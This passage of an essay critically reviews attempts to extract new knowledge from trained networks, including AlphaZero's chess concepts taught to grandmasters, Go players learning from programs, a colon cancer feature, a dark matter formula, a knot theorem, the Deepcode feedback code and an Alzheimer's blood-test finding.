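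The method can also miss concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may not correspond to a single direction, and that a plan may depend on several concepts at once. Suppose both players have castled, and one activation is 1 if White castled kingside, while another is 1 if Black did. Whether the kings are on opposite sides is an important concept, because it often leads to a race between attacks. But no weighted sum of the two activations can score both (1, 0) and (0, 1) above both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The method could find the concept only if the network computed a separate activation for it. Schut and colleagues reply that other researchers have found many complex concepts as single directions, and that their own method found useful ones despite the restriction.

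### What the concepts look like

In one prototype position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but according to AlphaZero's analysis it is the only way to keep an advantage.

Another concept comes with two published examples. In the first, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. White is better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on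 h6, but lost if it isn't. In the second example, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

Provoking a weakness, improving a piece and sacrificing material are standard chess ideas. Schut and colleagues say the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles. If so, the concepts are better described as new combinations of known ideas than as new to humans. Even this is provisional, because the filter does not search the chess literature. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure partly to avoid subjective judgments about novelty, and they point out that any description in words will make a new concept sound like existing ones.

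They also struggle to say what the concept is. They suggest that it involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, but this could describe a lot of good chess. They concede that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to ones that people have already named, they found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces.

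The researchers could not reliably describe the concepts, so they taught them to four grandmasters through examples. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 different puzzles afterwards.

### Later searches for chess concepts

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the comparison of good and bad lines to Leela, which outsiders can inspect. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The goal was to use these directions to discover and classify new strategic concepts, but a direction that is new to the researchers' catalogue isn't necessarily new to chess players. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the concepts that Schut and colleagues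 found as "machine-specific", but the novelty filter can't establish that.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) express concepts in words from the start, so they don't have to name a vector. Their method, BinProp, has a language model compare the continuations of two moves and look for properties that appear in one but not the other. They score each proposed concept by how well it generalises to new positions. BinProp's average score was nearly three times that of language models simply asked for an explanation, and it also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

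This is the same kind of comparison that Schut and colleagues make, but it uses moves instead of activations, so it is learning from behaviour and not reverse-engineering. The resulting concepts come with descriptions players can read. But the language model has to express every idea in existing vocabulary, so BinProp may have trouble with the concepts that Schut and colleagues most wanted to find, the ones people don't yet have words for.

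## Did chess grandmasters learn what was extracted from AlphaZero?

In the experiment by Schut and colleagues, the four grandmasters' success rate at finding AlphaZero's move rose from 25 to 47 per cent after they studied its solutions. The improvement probably wasn't just luck, but it is much less clear that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted, because they might have done just as well after studying any dozen of AlphaZero's moves.

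### How the experiment worked

In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues thank the players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world blitz champion; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world title in 2024, after the experiment. The researchers don't say which player got which score.

Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing:

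1. In the first phase, the player had two hours to choose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions and write down the reasoning behind it.
2. In the second, the player spent an hour studying the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuation and a few alternatives. These were lists of moves with no explanation.
3. In the third, the player had two hours for a new set of positions that illustrated the same concepts.

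The researchers randomly divided the positions between the first and third phases. They never told the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written reasoning was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
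| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 version in *PNAS*. The preprint gives only percentages and lists the fourth player's later score as 44 per cent, or 7 of 16, so the *PNAS* version seems to have one puzzle fewer.

### Could it be luck?

A simple comparison of the totals, which neither version of the paper includes, suggests luck is an unlikely explanation. If the players' chance of finding AlphaZero's move had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.024). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from about 4 to 40 percentage points.

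However, this test assumes that the 103 answers are independent, and they aren't. Being tired or in good form affects a player's results on a whole set of puzzles. Puzzles about the same concept may all be hard, and according to the preprint, some players saw the same puzzles. So the 103 answers contain less information than the test assumes.

One player, Grandmaster 1, also has a large effect on the result, accounting for five of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three players together went from 13 of 40 correct to 19 of 39, and a gap of that size would arise by chance more than 10 per cent of the time.

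Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept instead. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error can't be right, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it has to be at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence that the scores improved, but much weaker than the reported figure would imply.

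### A concept that one player may have learned

In the concept that the researchers describe in most detail, a bishop provokes a pawn move that makes a later queen sacrifice work. White gives up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which are worth about six together, so White seems to lose three points. Most queen sacrifices lead to checkmate or win the material back within a few moves. Here White gets neither and continues to bring out pieces, because Black's king will remain weak for a long time.

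The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase. After seeing the solution, the player called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the advanced pawn would give White's own pawns a target. In the third phase, the player solved two of the four new puzzles.

In one of these, White moves a bishop so that a black rook has to retreat to a passive square to defend a pawn, and White begins to play on the other side of the board only after that. In the other, Black moves a bishop to a square where it discourages White from advancing a pawn. The move also makes Black's bishop and rook more active.

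Neither solution involves provoking a pawn move or sacrificing a queen. They share a much more general idea with the earlier examples, something like restricting the opponent while improving one's own pieces. Chess players call such restriction prophylaxis, and Aron Nimzowitsch made it famous in the 1920s. The player may have understood something subtler that connects all these positions, but the published examples don't show it.

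An increase from zero to two is also easy to get by chance. If the player could have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles without any teaching, a random division of the puzzles would put both in the third phase 21 per cent of the time.

### A concept that a player did not learn

Another concept involves accepting a loss of material for space, meaning room for one's pieces to move. In one of the first-phase puzzles, White is a pawn down. AlphaZero advances the pawns next to its own king instead of trying to win back the lost pawn. This takes space from Black and exposes White's king, but Black's pieces are too passive to take advantage. The grandmaster found the first move of the plan but missed a quiet queen move that supports it.

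After studying AlphaZero's analysis, the player described the idea well, noting that White was in no hurry and that Black had "zero counterplay". But in a third-phase puzzle that required the same approach, the player chose a different move from AlphaZero, which again leaves White a pawn down and advances another pawn at the edge of the board. The player had considered this move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed there, and White's pawn keeps advancing until it damages Black's pawn structure.

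Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. They also note that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does. The player seems to have understood the idea in words but not when it was worth a pawn. That depends on the position, and four examples may not be enough to learn to judge it.

### Other explanations for the improvement

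The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen without the concept vectors. This omission is surprising because the researchers made that comparison when they taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero.

Without a control group, we can't tell whether the players learned specific concepts or AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues describe some features of that style, such as placing less value on material, switching between the two sides of the board and choosing slow plans over forcing ones. Someone who had just seen 12 of AlphaZero's solutions could guess that the next answer would be a quiet move that gains space. The players had also practised this kind of puzzle for two hours.

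In the *PNAS* version, Schut and colleagues respond to part of this objection. They accept that the first two phases may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that top players look for such moves anyway, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This is a reasonable argument about how hard the players searched, but it doesn't rule out that they learned what kind of move this particular program tends to play. Some of them may have known already, since Kramnik had co-written several papers about AlphaZero with members of the same team.

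Another problem is that only AlphaZero's move is marked correct, even if other moves are also good. In one position, AlphaZero makes a pawn move that leads to an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that several other moves also draw, and that this one gives up any chance that the opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero wasn't trained to favor one drawing move over another. The grandmaster called its choice "practically definitely a wrong move", which seems right.

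The researchers kept such puzzles because requiring one move to be much better than the rest would have left mostly short tactical puzzles and excluded the strategic ones that interested them. They checked that AlphaZero's evaluations were reliable, so its moves are generally good. But a player who switches from an equally good move to AlphaZero's hasn't become better at chess.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which Schut and colleagues attribute to overthinking. To interpret this, we would need to know how often the players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in the first phase.

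The researchers did not ask the players to state a rule or sort positions by concept, and they did not test them again weeks later. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They write more confidently in the abstract that the knowledge "can be transferred to human experts".

### A better experiment

Researchers could find out whether players learn specific concepts or AlphaZero's style by teaching each player half of the concepts and then testing the player on all of them. Players should improve mainly on the half they studied if they learn specific concepts, and on both halves if they learn the style. Even the original four players could have provided some evidence this way.

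A larger study could also have a second group of players spend the same time on equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games, chosen without using its activations. Half of each group would start with one set of puzzles and half with the other, to cancel out differences in difficulty between the sets. A strong program other than AlphaZero could score each move by how much it reduces the player's chance of winning, so that equally good moves would get equal credit.

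Researchers could also ask players which unseen positions are examples of a concept they had studied. This would test whether they recognise the concept even when they can't find the best move. A second test a few months later would show whether they remembered anything they had learned.

The study would need far more than four people. If players who studied the concepts found the right move 47 per cent of the time and the others 35 per cent, the study would need about 260 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 12 puzzles per player, that is 22 players per group, but more would be needed because answers from the same player aren't independent. Few grandmasters are as strong as these four, but many masters could take part. The researchers have published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons.

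### What Go players learned from AI

Go provides much more evidence than chess about how people learn from AI. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Programs of similar design soon became freely available, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that serious players now use them everywhere to teach and review games.

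*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the move it would have chosen instead. The smaller the gap, the better the human move. Professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman AI arrived. The players also made more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

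*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes findings by Choi and colleagues that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program came out. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving the most. This suggests that AlphaGo's victory was not enough by itself to improve play, and that players benefited from being able to consult a program about their own positions.

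The other finding comes from a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players in the army, who had no access to the free program, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. Army players may differ in other ways, such as how much time they have to practise, but they provide a comparison group, which the grandmaster experiment lacked.

Go players may be playing better because they have memorised the program's moves, especially in the opening, rather than because they have learned new concepts. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, which could be due to copying. The same paper reports an experiment in which people learned a planning task from one another in a chain. Adding an algorithm to the chain helped the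 people immediately after it, but the benefit soon disappeared further along. Shin and colleagues' finding about new moves is some evidence that players aren't only copying old patterns, but they could still have copied moves that were new to human Go directly from a program.

Go players learned from the moves that programs recommended and from the programs' estimates of who was winning, so nobody had to read a network's weights or activations. Top chess players also routinely study with engines, so a useful method of extracting concepts would have to teach them more than an ordinary session with an engine does.

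### What pathologists learned from a cancer model

Pathologists have learned to recognise a feature of colon cancer that researchers found by studying a neural network. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes a model trained to predict patients' survival from images of tumour tissue, without the researchers specifying which features to use. To find out what the model responded to, they sorted small patches of tissue into groups using the activations of a second network, which measures how similar images are. The group that the survival model most strongly associated with poor survival showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this pattern the tumor adipose feature, and people could recognise it with 87 to 95.5 per cent accuracy.

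*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could use the feature without the model. Two pathologists who co-wrote the study learned the feature by discussing example patches and some practice cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital under ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each case, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, in several places or widespread.

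They found the feature to be widespread in 63 patients, 40 of whom died within six years. Of the other 195 patients, 71 died in that time. After the researchers adjusted for the stage of the cancer, patients with the widespread feature had a death rate 1.87 times as high as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). The feature made no clear difference when it appeared in only one or a few places. Before discussing their disagreements, the two pathologists agreed in 90 per cent of cases on whether it was widespread.

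This is better evidence of useful learning than the chess experiment. The pathologists can state what they look for, and the researchers checked their scores against patients' survival rather than the model's output. The feature also helped predict survival after the researchers accounted for age, tumour grade and other standard information. But the study involved only two pathologists and one hospital, and it did not test whether the pathologists' own predictions about patients improved.

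Google says this is, to its knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. However, German pathologists independently described a very similar feature in 2021, the same year Google's researchers first described theirs. The pathologists had found it by eye, and defined it as direct contact between tumour cells and fat at the edge of the tumour, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (2021) reports that 25 per cent of 449 colon cancers had this contact, and that patients who had it died of the disease significantly sooner.

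Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared Google's feature with the human-defined one, direct contact between tumour cells and fat. Direct contact was visible in all 25 of the most typical patches that Google had published, and in 67 per cent of the 175 they examined. None of 125 patches without Google's feature showed it. The human definition may be more useful, because among cancers with no direct contact, patients whose tumour cells were merely close to fat did not have significantly worse outcomes.

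Unlike the chess concepts, this one has a clear description and a good deal of evidence. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from 5,932 patients and found that those whose tumours directly touched fat cells died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others. All the studies looked back at existing cases, so doctors don't yet know whether using the feature to choose treatments would benefit patients.

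## Has reading networks produced new knowledge in science and engineering?

Researchers found the colon cancer feature using a neural network, but pathologists can now look for it with an ordinary microscope. Reading trained networks has also given researchers a formula in cosmology, a theorem about knots, a communication code and a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The knot theorem has the best claim to be new, though people did most of the work.

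### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, turned parts of trained networks into equations using symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas. The program builds random formulas from the inputs, constants and operations such as multiplication and exponentials. It keeps the ones that fit the data best, alters and recombines them, and repeats this many times. Zheng and colleagues later applied symbolic regression to learned optimizers.

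Longer formulas usually fit a little better, so the program has to balance accuracy against length. It reports the best formula at each level of complexity c, and the researchers choose the one with the highest value of

$$-\frac{\Delta\log(\text{error})}{\Delta c}$$

which is the fall in the logarithm of the error for each unit of added complexity. Suppose the best formulas with complexities of 5, 7 and 12 have errors of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.09. Moving from the first to the second scores 0.80, and moving from the second to the third scores only 0.02, so the researchers would choose the second.

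This kind of search becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Suppose the answer has the form f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + …), and there are a billion candidate formulas for f and another billion for g. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ pairs. If a network has already learned f and g as separate parts, the program can fit each one separately and consider only two billion formulas.

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats the data as a set of objects with links between them. For each linked pair, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. Another part adds up the messages arriving at an object and uses the total to make a prediction about that object. Newtonian physics has the same structure, because the forces on an object add up and the total determines its acceleration.

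They first tried the method on simulated particles whose force laws they knew, training the network to predict each particle's acceleration. Messages of 100 numbers were unreadable. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the true forces explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the strongest message components. Limiting each message to two numbers, or adding a penalty that pushed most of the 100 towards zero, raised this to 100 per cent. But for electrically charged particles in two dimensions, the penalty gave only 0.4 per cent, while the two-number limit gave 95 per cent.

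For one component of the spring messages, symbolic regression found a formula that can be rearranged as

$$0.60\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)\Delta x + \left(1.36-\frac{1.37}{r}\right)\Delta y - 0.0025$$

where Δx and Δy give the displacement between two particles and r is the distance. Apart from small errors, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the force of a spring of length 1, measured along a slanted axis. The network had rediscovered the law in the simulation.

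The researchers then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict a halo's properties from its surroundings. The network received the positions, velocities and masses of 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe, and learned to predict the overdensity δ at each one, which is how far the density of matter there exceeds the average. With the penalty, only one number in each message carried information. Symbolic regression gave

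$$\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

Here M is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are fitted constants. Each neighbour contributes according to its mass, and distant neighbours contribute less. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that counts all the mass within a fixed distance equally and ignores the rest.

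The formula also worked better than the network on unfamiliar data. Cranmer and colleagues withheld the densest fifth of the halos from training and repeated the procedure, which produced a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network had an average error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the withheld halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, but the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula therefore does not copy the network very faithfully, which was an advantage on dense halos.

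The researchers call the formula new. It is probably a new combination of known ideas, since they note that it captures a well-known relationship between a halo's mass and its surroundings, and giving nearby objects more weight is a standard way to estimate density. They wrote the hand-designed formula themselves for the comparison, and it has three constants while the one from the network has seven, so the result doesn't show that the network's formula is better than the best one a cosmologist could write. They did all their testing on one simulation and left the physical interpretation to a later study.

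### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians classify knots by their invariants, quantities that don't change when you bend or stretch the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number. Others are geometric, such as the hyperbolic volume, which is defined for most knots and measures the space around the knot in a curved geometry. The two kinds come from quite different branches of mathematics, and few results connected them.

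In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants, to look for a connection between them. The network was right for 78 per cent of unseen knots, against a baseline of 25 per cent. Its wrong predictions were off by only 2, the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even.

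The researchers then used attribution, which estimates how much each input matters to a network's predictions. Their version averages the sensitivity of the loss L to an input $x_i$ over all the examples:

$$r_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The three numbers that stood out all describe the surface of a tube around the knot. This surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and its length is a single number. The other side, μ, runs around the tube and is a complex number, so it takes two numbers to describe. A second network given only these three numbers did about as well as the first.

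At this point the mathematicians took over. They plotted the data and defined a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

$$\mathrm{slope} = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.93 and μ is 0.72 + 1.02i, which gives a slope of 1.83. Its signature is 0. A more complicated knot has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. The signature is generally about half the slope, and a linear model using only the slope was also right 78 per cent of the time.

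The researchers first conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature could grow no faster than the knot's volume. This was true of several large datasets, but they then generated about 36,000 knots of a special kind to test it and found counterexamples. They revised the conjecture and proved that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma-\mathrm{slope}|\le \frac{c\,\mathrm{vol}}{\mathrm{inj}^3}$$

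where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. The proof is in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021). It constructs a surface with the knot as its edge, shows that the volume and injectivity radius limit how complicated the surface is, and then applies an older theorem that calculates the signature from any such surface.

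This result appears to be new to humans. Davies and colleagues found similar-looking quantities in earlier work, but none that seemed to connect hyperbolic geometry to the signature. A later study, *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result from applying machine learning to knots. The proof doesn't mention the network, so readers can accept the theorem without trusting the network. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses the case to argue that an opaque network can contribute to a discovery without playing any part in justifying it.

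Accounts differ on how much the network contributed. DeepMind (2021) wrote that attribution had guided Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope. Davis (2021) went through the project step by step in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* and found that machine learning only showed that a pattern existed and picked out the three inputs. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, stated both conjectures, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

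Davis also argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only a dozen inputs and millions of examples. I find this convincing because the slope is a fairly simple ratio, and it alone predicts the signature as well as the network did.

Attribution also told Davies and colleagues which inputs the network was sensitive to, but not how it combined them, and it may not compute anything like the slope. Even the ranking of inputs can vary between networks. *KAN* (2024) repeated the analysis with a different type of network and again found that the sides of the parallelogram mattered most. However, the new network relied mainly on the real part of μ, while *KAN* reports that the original relied mainly on the imaginary part.

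Davis gives machine learning more credit for the *Nature* paper's second result, in a branch of algebra called representation theory. The task was to predict a short polynomial from a diagram that could have as many as 362,880 points. Attribution showed that certain links appeared unusually often in the parts of the diagram that mattered to the prediction, although the network had received no labels for the links. The mathematicians had not expected this pattern. It led them to a way of splitting the diagram in two, and they proved that a formula could then recover the polynomial. Davis agrees that ordinary statistics would not have been a substitute with inputs this large. But mathematicians still had to recognise the links as a meaningful type and work out why they mattered.

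### A code for noisy channels

An error-correcting code adds extra signals to a message so that the receiver can recover it despite noise. Sometimes the sender gets feedback, a copy of the received signal. Feedback can make short messages much more reliable, although Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that it can't raise the capacity of a standard noisy channel. In the best-known feedback scheme, which Schalkwijk and Kailath published in 1966, the sender transmits the message once and then keeps transmitting the error that remains in the receiver's estimate.

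In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained one recurrent network as a sender and another as a receiver, and called the pair Deepcode. It turns 50 bits into 150 signals. It first sends every bit as 1 or −1. For each bit, it then sends two numbers called parity symbols, which the sender network computes from the bit and the noise that the feedback has revealed. Deepcode did better than the older schemes when the feedback was noisy, but it has more than 65,000 parameters, and how it worked was mostly unclear.

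In *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code*, Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024) looked for a version of Deepcode that people could understand. Training a new network from scratch, with five numbers in its state instead of 50, worked better than compressing the trained one. They set the smallest weights in the sender to zero and plotted the behaviour of each remaining part.

The smaller network saves power by correcting only the noise that does harm. Suppose the sender transmits a 1. If the noise is +0.6, the receiver gets 1.6 and still reads it as a 1, so the sender adds no correction. If the noise is −1.4, the receiver gets −0.4 and would read it as a 0. The sender then puts a scaled copy of −1.4 in the first parity symbol and the negative of that copy in the second. The receiver can subtract one from the other to estimate the noise and remove it.

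Noise also affects the parity symbols. The sender corrects for this using two numbers in its state, which are normally 1 and −1 and cancel out. If the noise in one bit's parity symbols is bad enough to mislead the receiver, one of these numbers changes, which shifts both of the next bit's parity symbols in the same direction. The receiver adds those two symbols together. This cancels the next bit's own correction, which has opposite signs in the two symbols, and leaves the signal about the earlier bit.

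Zhou and colleagues wrote these rules as formulas for the sender and receiver, with 43 adjustable parameters. In *Higher-order Interpretations of Deepcode, a Learned Feedback Code* (Zhou, Devroye and colleagues, 2024), they extended the formulas by examining messages that the formulas got wrong but a seven-number network got right. In these messages, large noise had shifted both of the next bit's parity symbols in the same direction. They added terms for these cases and a receiver that passes information forwards and backwards between bits, which brought the total to 90 parameters.

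The table gives error rates with perfect feedback when the signal and the noise have equal power.

| Code | Wrong bits per million |
|---|---|
| Retrained network, 5 numbers in its state | 64 |
| Formulas with 43 parameters | 76 |
| Retrained network, 7 numbers in its state | 4.0 |
| Formulas with 90 parameters | 8.6 |

The formulas lose a little accuracy at this noise level. With a stronger signal, at 2 decibels, the 43-parameter formulas made 0.6 errors per billion bits, while the network they came from made 8.4. Zhou and colleagues suspect that errors are so rare at that strength that the network has too few to learn from. The 43-parameter formulas do better than the original Deepcode when the signal is strong but worse when it is weak. The 90-parameter formulas also do worse than the original at −1 decibel.

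These numbers show that the formulas make a good code, but they are weaker evidence about how Deepcode works. Zhou and colleagues trained the formulas to transmit bits, not to reproduce the network's signals, and they analysed smaller networks instead of the original. They did find that the original's parity symbols respond to noise in a very similar way, with a response that is flat for harmless noise and sloped for harmful noise.

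The code is best described as a new combination of existing ideas. Transmitting the receiver's error goes back to Schalkwijk and Kailath. Saving power when the receiver is already right isn't new either. In 2011, Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú published a scheme for sending a single bit in which the signal shrinks as the receiver becomes more confident of the right answer.

The same group has since designed a better code by hand. *Nonlinear Posterior-Mean Feedback Codes for AWGN Channels* (Zhou, Devroye and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's earlier formulas as approximations of learned codes and uses what the group had learned to motivate the new design. The sender works out the receiver's average guess, given everything received so far, and transmits a signal proportional to the difference between that guess and the true message. Suppose the message is a single bit, either 1 or −1, and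 its true value is 1. If the receiver assigns this value a probability of 0.9, the average guess is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and the difference is 0.2. If the probability is only 0.1, the average guess is −0.8 and the difference is 1.8, so the signal is nine times as strong.

For a single bit, the new code is the same as the 2011 scheme, but it also works for longer messages. In tests on short messages with perfect feedback, it had the lowest error rate of the codes that Zhou and colleagues compared, including learned codes with far more parameters. Its designers derived it mathematically rather than extracting it from a network, but studying Deepcode had shown them that nonlinear, power-saving corrections were worth pursuing.

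Other learned codes have given mixed results. In *Deep Broadcast Feedback Codes*, Malayter, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed a scheme inspired by learned codes for one sender with several receivers. The learned codes beat the analytical ones at the same message length, though the analytical ones did better when the signal was strong. *Deep Variable-Length Feedback Codes* (2026) found that a newer learned code first sends the message and then cancels the accumulated noise, which is a rediscovery of the 1966 scheme.

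### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most prominent recent claim comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In January 2026, its *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a study of Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights. Another company, Prima Mente, had trained Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente ran Pleiades on these fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect the disease.

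Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that the activations contained both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but not which one the classifier used. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into separate features, and used attribution to measure each feature's contribution. Nine features, all closely related to fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

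They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 measures in all, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. A simple statistical model combined these into a score, which they tested on 25 people from a separate group of patients and controls. They report the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, and is 0.5 for guessing.

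| Measures used | AUROC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Testing on a separate group was a good choice, because the people differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. But 25 people are very few, so the interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. The study gives some evidence that fragment length helps, but can't establish that it works better than the older measures. The score did no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is weak evidence that it is specific to Alzheimer's.

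Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Interpretability can't settle this, because fragment length would be the classifier's main feature in either case. The company says validation in larger groups is under way, and the trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time. No independent group seems to have replicated the finding yet.

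If the result holds up, it will be a new combination of a known measurement with a different disease. Cancer researchers have used DNA fragment lengths to detect tumours since at least 2019, and Goodfire claims that nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. Attribution again only identified a quantity, while people chose the seven measures, partly from the cancer research, and built the model that uses them.

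Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a summary of the company's projects, calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. That claim is premature for a result from 25 test subjects. The company also offers predictions of whether each of 4.2 million genetic variants causes disease, with explanations. These could be useful to doctors, but they don't provide a biological principle that people can apply without the model.

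### Why these networks were readable

The researchers usually had to simplify a network before they could read it. Cranmer and colleagues could not recognise the forces in messages of 100 numbers, even though that network also predicted accelerations. Zhou and colleagues had to replace a state of 50 numbers with one of five or seven. In the knot project, the inputs were already quantities that mathematicians had named, and only three of them mattered. Pleiades is far larger, but Goodfire took from it a single familiar quantity that researchers could measure directly. These cases provide little evidence that people could read a complicated, unfamiliar idea out of a large network.

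Researchers could also test the results without relying on the network. Mathematicians could prove the knot theorem, engineers could count wrong bits, and Goodfire could compare its scores with diagnoses. This made it less important to describe the network exactly. The dark matter formula differs noticeably from the network it came from, but Cranmer and colleagues checked it against the simulation and found that it predicted the densest halos better than the network did. Schut and colleagues had no comparable test for their chess concepts, because they counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero preferred it.

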